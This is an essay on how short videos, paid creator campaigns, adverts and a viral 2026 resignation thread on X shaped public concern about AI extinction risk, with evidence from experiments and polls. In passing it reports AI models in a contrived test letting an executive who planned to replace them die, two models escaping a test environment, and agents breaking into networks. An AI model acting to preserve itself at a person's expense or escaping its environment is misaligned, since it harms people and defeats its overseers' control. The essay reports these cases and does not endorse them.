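### What people learn from short videos

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of what a clip can do. People generally remember less of the news when a presenter delivers it on screen than when they read it. Melvin DeFleur and colleagues (1992) gave students the same stories in different media, and the students recalled more from newspapers and text on a computer than from television or radio. The medium may matter less for persuasion. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested messages from 72 short political clips on 7,609 Americans, who watched the video, read a detailed transcript or got neither. Video made people somewhat more likely to believe that an event had happened, but it changed their attitudes only slightly more than the transcript did.

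This suggests that clips are better suited to showing events, such as an AI system misbehaving in a test, than to making abstract arguments. It also means the pictures are unlikely to make up for whatever a clip leaves out of the argument.

Viewers' impressions are a poor guide to what they learn from short videos, because a video can seem informative to someone who couldn't repeat any of it. In an experiment in *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 100 crowdworkers rated short AI-generated videos about research papers. They found the videos from the researchers' new tool more engaging than those from two existing tools and about as informative, but these ratings don't show how much they learned.

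A feed may also make people forget what they meant to do. Francesco Chiossi and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people a task in which they had to remember to respond to certain words, and interrupted them for ten minutes. Those who spent the break on TikTok did worse afterwards, while those who used Twitter, watched YouTube or rested did not. The laboratory study was small, but its result is consistent with Spartz's complaint. Someone who sees a clip about AI and decides to look into it later may forget to do so after watching a dozen more clips.

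### Tests in real feeds

The best evidence in favour of short videos comes from advertising experiments, which test people while they are using a platform normally. For *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made cartoons of about 90 seconds that teach people to spot manipulation techniques, such as presenting a false choice between two options. They ran two of the cartoons as YouTube adverts in the United States. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers and a comparison group one question, which 22,632 people answered. Viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique. The effect is small, but each view cost only about five cents. If 5% means five more people in every hundred, the adverts cost about a dollar for each additional person who could recognise the technique when asked within a day.

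Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to change beliefs, which is harder. For *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising*, they ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. In the videos, people whom conservatives might trust told their own stories about climate change. In a survey of 1,600 people, Republicans' understanding that climate change is happening, caused by humans and harmful rose by several percentage points. A month-long campaign is closer to Trazzi's idea of repeated exposure than to a single clip, and it worked on an audience that had heard the message before and mostly rejected it.

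Short videos can change what people do. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Emily Breza and colleagues (2021) used Facebook adverts to show millions of Americans short videos in which doctors and nurses asked them to stay at home. They randomly chose which counties and postal areas would get more adverts. In the days before the holidays, people in the counties with more adverts cut the distance they travelled by about one percentage point more than people elsewhere. Recorded COVID-19 infections afterwards were 3.5% lower in the areas that got the videos. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself didn't change. The study is evidence against the view that nobody acts on a very short video, although staying at home is a simple request and viewers already knew about the virus.

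Susan Athey and colleagues (2023) analysed 819 randomised tests of COVID-19 vaccine adverts on Facebook and Instagram, not all of them videos. On average, the adverts shifted people's stated beliefs by about 1%, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced. At that price, the $26,000 that Trazzi's summer of clips cost would influence about 7,600 people. The clips would have matched that if they changed one person's mind for every 680 views or so. Even that rate may be hard to reach, because most of the views lasted a few seconds and many were of clips about something else.

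Few of these studies report how long the effects last. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with more than 11,000 people on lessons about manipulation like those in Roozenbeek's cartoons. The effects of reading a text or watching a video could last for a month. How long the protection lasted depended largely on how well people remembered the lesson, and a reminder helped. If the same is true of AI risk, a second clip a few weeks later could help more than making the first one longer.

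| Study | Where people saw the message | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeFleur and colleagues | Laboratory | Soon after |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Online survey | Immediately |
| Chiossi and colleagues | Laboratory, using real apps | Minutes later |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues | YouTube | Within a day |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Online adverts in two districts | After a month of adverts |
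| Breza and colleagues | Facebook | Over the holidays and the following weeks |
| Athey and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | Soon after |
| Maertens and colleagues | Online studies | Up to a month later and beyond |

Trazzi's clips depended on the feed to reach newcomers, whereas an advertiser can pay to reach people to whom the feed might never have shown the video.

Neither Trazzi nor Abramovitch cited a randomised test of short clips about AI extinction, and the closest published experiments each lack something such a test would need. The Existential Risk Observatory's experiment had no comparison group, Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, and Blue Rose Research measured support for Democrats. A campaign could use Roozenbeek's method to run one of Trazzi's clips as an advert, keep it from a random share of the people it would otherwise reach, and ask both groups a week later what might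 cause human extinction.

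## Campaigns that pay or recruit established creators

Besides buying ads, a campaign can pay creators to present its message to the people who already watch them. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration on YouTube in 2025 got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, which got 1.8 million views.

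ControlAI might have done better by spending the same money on its own channel, but Drew Spartz thinks a new channel usually takes years to gain any traction, and 80,000 Hours was unusual in gaining it with one video.

The audiences also differ, because people who clicked on the AI 2027 video had chosen to watch something about AI, while regular SciShow viewers mostly came for the channel and would have watched an episode on another topic if ControlAI had not paid for this one. Self-selection should therefore be weaker for the SciShow episode, and more of its reach should be counterfactual. Some self-selection remains because YouTube still shows each episode mainly to people its algorithm predicts will enjoy it.

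Campaigners also lose some of this advantage through their choice of creators. The Inquirer found that campaigners mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI, such as the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI. Such creators are easier to persuade and less likely to get the facts wrong, but their audiences have probably heard more about AI than a baking channel's audience has.

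### Does the trust come with the audience?

There is decent evidence that creators can change political opinions, and that less political creators do so more effectively. For *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (2025), Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim and colleagues asked Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them to answer quizzes about the posts. Those participants moved towards more liberal positions. Creators who posted mostly about non-political topics had a larger effect per political video than creators who posted mostly about politics, and participants trusted them more.

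That is encouraging for campaigns that want creators from unrelated fields, such as baking, to talk about AI. However, the participants followed these creators for months and had a financial reason to pay attention, whereas a sponsored episode is one video among many. The creators in the study also presumably believed what they said. Green told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views about AI, and that he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His openness is to his credit, but viewers can trust him and still come away unworried, which limits how much ControlAI can rely on viewers' trust in him to support its strongest claim.

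### Two thousand emails

ControlAI wants people to write to their lawmakers, so its campaigns leave a better record of what viewers did than most. In the best-known example, a video by Siliconversations, a small animated channel funded by the Future of Life Institute, produced more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel that makes polished cartoons about science and the future. Trazzi, who had asked ControlAI's staff, reported that this collaboration got far more views but many fewer emails.

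He did not give a number for it. For a rough idea of the gap, take a video with 1.6 million views, as many as ControlAI's paid collaboration of 2025 got. If it had produced 2,000 emails, the rate would have been

2,000 / 1,600,000 = 0.125%,

which is a twentieth of the 2.5% that Siliconversations achieved.

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations was relentless. The whole video was about getting viewers to write to a representative, whereas most videos about AI risk explain the subject and leave a link for viewers who want to act. This is plausible, but the two audiences also differed. People who follow a small channel that often covers AI are probably keener, and so more likely to write, than people to whom YouTube shows a well-made cartoon. One channel could test this by making a video of each kind.

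Email counts are also a limited measure. One person can write to several lawmakers, and if all 2,000 emails had gone to the House of Representatives, each district would have received fewer than five. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that elected representatives take personal messages very seriously when they take some effort to write, which is a reason to think five letters would matter only if they were thoughtful rather than identical. Counting emails also misses any effect of the 97.5% of views that produced none. Trazzi concedes that the larger Rational Animations audience might eventually do useful things that nobody will trace back to its videos.

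### Grants for creators, and adverts on children and work

The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, now also pays other people to produce media. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Inquirer that it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A year's budget split evenly among 30 projects would give each $40,000, a quarter of what 80,000 Hours spent on the AI 2027 video.

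The Institute has spent far more on conventional advertising. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs describes an $8 million American campaign running in February 2026. In one 60-second advert, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and tells viewers that machines cannot raise children. In another, the narrator praises the hands that built America, and the advert ends with a written call to "regulate AI". Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

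Both adverts use themes that came first in Seismic's message test, children and work. The drawback of this strategy is that someone who saw both would not learn that the Institute thinks AI could be an extreme, large-scale risk, even though it describes its purpose as steering technology away from such risks.

An advantage of adverts over almost everything else campaigners make is that people see them without choosing to. If the Institute paid $25 per thousand showings of a one-minute advert and everyone watched to the end, $8 million would buy 320 million showings, or 40 viewer-minutes per dollar. The AI 2027 video got about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. But a minute with someone who would never click on a video about AI may be worth many minutes with someone who would.

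The same $8 million would fund the accelerator for 80 months. Smaller groups are frustrated about funding. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots advocacy, along with communications, is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency. Gates used to do this work full time and holds many of these views tentatively.

### From romance novels to rogue AI

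The Frame Fellowship recruits creators instead of paying for individual videos. For eight weeks in early 2026, it supported about a dozen people who already had audiences for other subjects, including former climate activists and someone from BookTok, the part of TikTok where people recommend novels. In return, they had to devote 60% of their posts to the effects of AI on society. Most were unfamiliar with the vocabulary of AI safety.

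At the closing event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish told the fellows to stop using technical terms that most people outside the field don't know, such as "mesa-optimizer" (roughly, an AI that has picked up goals of its own in training). Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, now runs the research nonprofit Palisade. He practises explaining AI risk to strangers in bars and taxis. He tells them he is an AI researcher and thinks we might all die, and they ask him to go on.

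This is hard to reconcile with Seismic's test, in which messages about extinction had the lowest average score. An anecdote is weaker evidence than a survey of 1,063 people, and leaving a conversation with someone in the next seat is harder than swiping past a video. But the test only asked people to compare sentences. Ladish's listeners have a reason to take the sentence seriously because he works on the problem, and they can question him about it.

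The fellowship can add audiences like Janet Oganah's. She was born in Kenya, has lived most of her adult life in London and posts on TikTok as JatGPT. Her audience is about 70% women and includes people in East Africa, Britain, the United States and the wider African diaspora. By contrast, nearly everyone Abramovitch asked about YouTubers was at a workspace or a social evening in San Francisco. In Georgiadis's experiment for the Existential Risk Observatory, women's estimates of the risk rose more than men's, so an audience like Oganah's might be unusually responsive.

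Oganah mostly covers AI through work and jobs, though. That satisfies the 60% rule, which counts workplace automation as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could complete the programme without mentioning extinction. Her viewers hear about AI from someone familiar, and some may be readier to listen when she or someone else raises the larger danger. A good test of the programme would be whether the fellows keep covering AI after the rule lapses, which would be easy to check by counting their posts.

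### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Campaigns pay creators partly because they know how to get people to click. ControlAI's collaborations include a video with the clickbait-style title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz told the fellows that one video reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in its title.

The word "murder" almost certainly refers to a scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave AI models a story in which an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived, and no real person was in danger.

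Within the story, then, "murder" is a fair description of what the model did, and perhaps fairer than "blackmail", since letting someone die is worse. Outside the story it is false, as people who saw only the title had no way of knowing. If 5% of showings led to a click, 10 million views took

10,000,000 / 0.05 = 200 million showings of the title.

Many people will have seen it more than once.

Watching the video may not correct the impression left by its title. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) found that slightly misleading headlines, compared with accurate ones, could distort what people remembered and inferred from a news article even when they had read all of it. A title such as "In a test, an AI let a man die" would be nearly as alarming and much harder to misread. It might also get fewer clicks. Spartz could measure the difference, because YouTube lets creators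 test titles against each other.

Spartz has since moved from covering the industry to making narrative videos, some about how a superhuman AI could take over. He said stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The retitled video is at least based on a real experiment, which a sceptical viewer can look up.

### Three hundred million subscribers

The largest attempt to recruit creators began in the autumn of 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes #TeamHuman as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which is running the campaign's petition to lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced on October 8 that it had launched three initiatives within a week to mobilise creators, the music industry and others.

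Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a short statement that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it. Its one demand is a slowdown, which governments would enforce by tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI needs and creating an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. The Center planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The site's list of dangers starts with fake content, unaccountable companies and artists competing with copies of themselves, and ends with the most serious, human extinction.

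The creators who have signed include Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who builds elaborate gadgets, and Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel. Team Human says that they have more than 300 million subscribers between them. This seems to be a plain sum, since the 21 largest channels alone add up to about 276 million:

| Channels | Subscribers | Share of the 276 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Rober | 83.1 million | 30% |
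| The next four (Kurzgesagt, Rebecca Zamolo, Preston, The Infographics Show) | 82.3 million | 30% |
| The remaining 16 | 110.8 million | 40% |

A sum of subscribers counts a person once for every channel that person follows. Zamolo and another signatory, Matt Slays, are a couple who appear in each other's videos, so many of their 32 million subscribers must be the same people. The total also covers the whole world, while the petition goes to two capitals. And several of the biggest channels make games and challenge videos that children love. A nine-year-old can tell a parent about AI but can't vote. Suppose that the average subscriber follows two of the channels, a third of them live in the United States and 60% of those are adults. All three numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the total shrinks:

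300 million × 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 30 million American adults.

Those 30 million would hear about the campaign only if the creators talked about it, since a signature on a website doesn't reach viewers by itself. SciShow has roughly eight million subscribers, but ControlAI's episode got only 1.8 million views, about 22% as many, and some of those came from people who don't subscribe. Rober's videos often pass 20 million views, so one on this subject could easily overtake the AI 2027 video. Kurzgesagt has covered AI at length, and Wiblin recommends one of its videos for sending to friends.

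Kurzgesagt has 25 million subscribers but depends on YouTube to reach them. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Mistakes Popular Science Channel For AI Slop*, reports that in August YouTube wrongly penalised the channel for AI-generated content, which Kurzgesagt had warned its viewers about, and that it had to take down a video about microscopic predators.

The creators also warn about different things. The maker of Joseph's Machines signed because of the July attack on Hugging Face and fears what more powerful systems might do. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and because she worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Only the first creator's concern is about losing control of AI. A broad coalition can still get a slowdown, but followers of Nikole and Hoyos may learn that AI harms the environment or spreads misinformation without learning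 that it might kill them.

Neither a signature count for Team Human nor a total view count for videos about the campaign appears to be public. If viewers signed at the same rate as Siliconversations' viewers sent emails, every million views would bring 25,000 signatures. The rate could be higher, because filling in a form is easier than writing to a politician. In August, YouTube announced a change to how it counts views (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*), so view counts for a video from this autumn may not be comparable with those for one from 2025.

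Polls won't isolate the campaign's effect either, because it began a few weeks after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the resignation had already brought a surge of attention to AI risk.

### Who is paying?

Viewers who trust a creator may feel cheated when they learn that a campaign paid for a video. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions. Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments on sponsored content and found that people who saw a disclosure were better at recognising the advertising and thought somewhat less of both the brand and the source.

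Keeping the funding secret is riskier than disclosing it. In August 2025, Wired reported that Chorus, a programme for Democratic-leaning creators, had offered some of them up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could say about the funding. Some participants disputed the account but had to spend days defending themselves instead of talking about politics.

A sponsored episode is easy to label, but videos made under a fellowship or grant are harder because no one pays for any particular video. A Frame fellow who posted once a day would make 56 videos in eight weeks, and at least 34 of them would have to be about AI. Viewers have as much reason to want to know about the fellowship as about a sponsor, although platforms designed their labels for product advertising. A line in the creator's profile for the length of the fellowship would be enough to disclose it.

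Supporters of the AI industry also pay for persuasion, and they have more money. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump back super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to one of these super PACs, was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China. Wiblin says he sees bot accounts on X every day that post in favour of racing ahead, though he concedes that nobody knows for sure who is behind them. He wants ordinary people to answer them under their own names. Campaigners who complain about their opponents' hidden funding will have to be stricter than those opponents about declaring their own.

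### Alarmism and the backlash against "doomers"

The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The word "imminent" matters, because Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a median estimate of a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Creators would misrepresent expert opinion by telling viewers either that experts expect everyone to die soon or that experts think it can't happen.

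After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, critics including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One attack can't show that warnings about extinction make people violent, and people have attacked politicians over much smaller fears. Still, it is bad for people to become convinced that everyone will die without hearing of anything they can do about it. This is another argument for videos like Siliconversations' that give viewers a lawful way to act.

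The political objection is that the campaigns turn AI safety into one side's cause. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' dislike of AI. The super PACs accuse the same people of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors include some of the movement's biggest donors. Sacks assumes that the campaigns have changed public opinion a great deal, but the campaigns themselves can't show that they have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now criticises it, has nearly the opposite complaint, that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

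Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, gave the Inquirer a more careful version of the objection. She said money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field, so policymakers see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, and civil rights questions get less attention than they need.

Campaigners have responded by recruiting allies who disagree on most other issues. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of trade unions for teachers and actors, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, as well as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Seismic. Hickok's own organisation signed it. Cumming often points out that Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader are on the same side. When people called the Future of Life Institute's adverts anti-technology, it said the adverts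 were "pro-human".

Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition for the declaration, aims to become the largest public campaign on AI in history. It covers surveillance, addicted children, energy bills, health care costs and propaganda, along with a line about AI wiping people out. A coalition this wide is difficult to dismiss as a few doomers. But a reader who signs because of an electricity bill hasn't necessarily taken in the warning about extinction, and the signatures don't show which readers have.

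### When a creator loses face

A campaign that relies on a creator's credibility also suffers when that creator gets into trouble. Green has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels. In late July 2026, fans noticed him say "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use, and accused him of reading an AI-written script. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, reports that Green denied this but admitted relying too heavily on ChatGPT for research. He apologised and said he would pause some of his work.

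Green used AI as many office workers do every day, and he wrote the disputed sentence himself. His fans minded because of what they expected from him. Joe Hanson, who presents a science programme for the American public broadcaster PBS, says in Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* that trust is a science communicator's "currency". Others in the business drew the same lesson. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many creators and the companies that work with them began to reconsider their own use of AI.

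Campaigns about AI are more exposed to this risk than most. Many of the people most likely to applaud a warning about AI dislike the technology altogether, and they will be the first to notice a creator who uses it. Team Human is especially vulnerable because its first complaint is that so much of the internet is fake. A campaign can spread the risk over many creators, as Team Human does, and can ask them beforehand how they use AI.

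No published figures show whether the affair made Green's viewers trust him less about AI, but it clearly led him to pause some projects, including his personal channel. He had interviewed Bernie Sanders and one of the writers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on that channel, both without a sponsor.

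## The resignation thread of September 2026

A few weeks before Team Human began, seven posts on X by Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old, led television news in the United States and Britain to cover the risk of human extinction from AI. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced that he had resigned. In his first post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". In his third he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

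Coxon's complaint was narrower than those lines suggest. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He thought his colleagues carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

### Five days from X to Tom's Guide

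The story spread beyond X almost at once, with Coxon's help. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog (paddo, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the third post. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

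On September 9 the conservative Daily Wire ran Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, which reported 86 million views by that morning. The Indian broadcaster NDTV also covered the story, as did the American public broadcaster PBS in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That night Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Pearl (2026) noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, written for the technology site Gizmodo, that somebody had already written a Wikipedia article about Coxon.

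Politicians responded nearly as quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty. On September 13, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The same day, Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explained why people were suddenly talking about AI killing them. Tom's Guide mostly publishes buying advice for products such as phones and mattresses, so some of its readers must have come across the idea without looking for it.

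### What the 169 million views were views of

By September 13 the first post had 169 million views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can count several times. The post is 39 words long and takes about ten seconds to read. If every view was a full reading, the total was

169,000,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 28 million minutes,

or a third of the time people spent on 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video.

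The first post also doesn't mention extinction. Anyone who read only that post learned that a researcher thought two companies were reckless about self-improving superintelligence. The claim about killing everyone came two posts later. According to Zeteo's September 10 article, that post had 24.1 million views and the first had over 150 million. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million, more than the post he was replying to. Together, the reply and that post had about 64 million views, less than half as many as the first post, and that total includes at least two views from anyone who saw both.

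Journalists closed much of this gap by putting the extinction claim in their headlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) is typical. They were less careful to report Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low, though Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quoted it.

A post on X had drawn this many views before. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which reportedly passed 100 million views. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his own job and that other office workers would be next, and he compared the moment to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic. The essay takes about 20 minutes to read, so its view count is an even weaker measure of readership than Coxon's. The comparison is still useful because Shumer was neither resigning from a leading AI company nor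 accusing one. His main subject was work, the theme that came first in Seismic's message test. An extinction warning has now drawn at least as many views on the same platform, which no one would have expected from Seismic's ranking.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings from inside the industry since 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". His warning drew roughly one million views in two days.

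Leike was also an insider, more senior than Coxon, and he attacked his employer in a phrase that people still quote. Coxon still got about 28 times as many views, which makes some popular explanations look weak. An insider, a conflict with an employer and a quotable line cannot be enough to explain why so many people saw Coxon's thread.

Personal cost doesn't explain the difference either. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But he had been there for only four months and still owns shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more in 2024, but far fewer people noticed at the time. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

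September stands out because current employees of the companies agreed publicly, under their own names. Besides Hubinger and Marks, they included Anna Wang and Drake Thomas at Anthropic and Jason Wolfe at OpenAI. paddo thinks this is why the thread spread, since a resignation that the head of alignment science endorses with a number is closer to a disclosure than to one person's claim. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

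Hubinger replied early enough for most of the views to have come afterwards, so his reply may have helped the thread spread. It may instead be that the thread was already spreading and drew attention to his reply. Hourly view counts might show which happened, but nobody seems to have published any.

The other possible explanation is the events of that summer. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence on September 3, the same day OpenAI released its Astra model. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres since February, so many were already angry with AI companies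 for reasons unrelated to extinction.

But the July letter had the incident, the insiders and far more signatures, and it drew a much smaller reaction. One difference is that people seem unlikely to repeat a phrase like "deliberately pacing" in conversation. Perhaps the thread got its reaction only because it had a plain sentence about dying, colleagues confirmed it, and that summer's events made it believable.

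That is a guess based on one success and a few failures. The posts, replies and dates are on record, but any explanation of why the thread spread is an inference, and chance may have mattered a great deal. Lichtenberg describes research on *information cascades*, in which people copy those who acted before them, so a small early advantage can decide which of several similar messages spreads. He adds that a cascade can carry a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right.

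### Did people change their minds?

Pollsters published many polls in the following month, and some of the headlines suggested that the country was in shock. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu's *ABD'lilerin çoğunluğu yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that 17% of respondents called this almost certain, 20% thought the risk was seriously high, and a third chose "moderate".

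Much of this belief already existed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet only 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely in the June 2026 poll that Jain describes. It is unlikely that half of the worried people stopped thinking so in eight months while AI agents were breaking into computer networks. Differences in wording and samples must account for most of that drop, and they could just as easily account for the rise to two-thirds.

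Asking the same question before and after the resignation avoids this problem. Quinnipiac University Poll did so, though not about extinction. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than the one from April 2025, so opinion had worsened before Coxon resigned and then barely changed. People could still have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm from AI in their daily lives.

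There is some evidence on the other side. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) uses a survey from September 18 to 21, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The rise in concern may well be real, but it can't be attributed to the thread because, within the same three weeks, OpenAI released Astra, Sanders announced his bill and Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together.

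The most quoted number on policy comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill, which would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. Common Dreams reports that 68% would support the bill and 25% would oppose it, with 63% support among Republicans. The firm released the result on September 9, one day after the thread, so it almost certainly finished most of its interviews beforehand. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, is dated September 3, so the survey probably took place in the few days between. The result is therefore a baseline, though it is easy to mistake for a reaction to Coxon's resignation because it appeared alongside that news.

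Later polls found less support for a pause, which doesn't mean that the thread put people off:

| Poll | Published | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 9 | Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a ban | 68% support |
| Politico | September 16 | Pause development, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 30 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

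People tend to choose "slow down" when a survey offers it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The top and bottom rows differ by 38 points, far more than any single thread could plausibly have moved opinion, so measuring such a change requires asking the same question each time.

Whether AI became a higher priority is even less clear. In June, 6% of voters put it among their two most important issues. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but respondents did not have to weigh this against other issues, such as food prices. Unprompted awareness might have risen most, since a week of headlines would bring AI to mind when someone asks for three causes of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's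 latest survey round, which found 34% unprompted awareness, took place before the thread.

There is also no good evidence on how long the attention lasted. The first post had gained about 86 million views by the first morning, but it gained only about 19 million between September 10 and 13. Political attention lasted longer. In an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said President Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). No poll from November or December appears to repeat any of September's questions about extinction, and nobody seems to have published a count of news stories or an analysis of Google searches. After the television film *The Day After* aired, people thought more about nuclear war for several weeks and then went back to normal. The safest forecast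 is that attention to AI risk will follow the same pattern, though AI, unlike nuclear weapons, produces new incidents every month.

### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Coxon put that sentence in his third post because he expected the criticism that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, which raises their valuations, and to invite regulation that only the largest companies could afford. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at the time, so the suspicion is reasonable.

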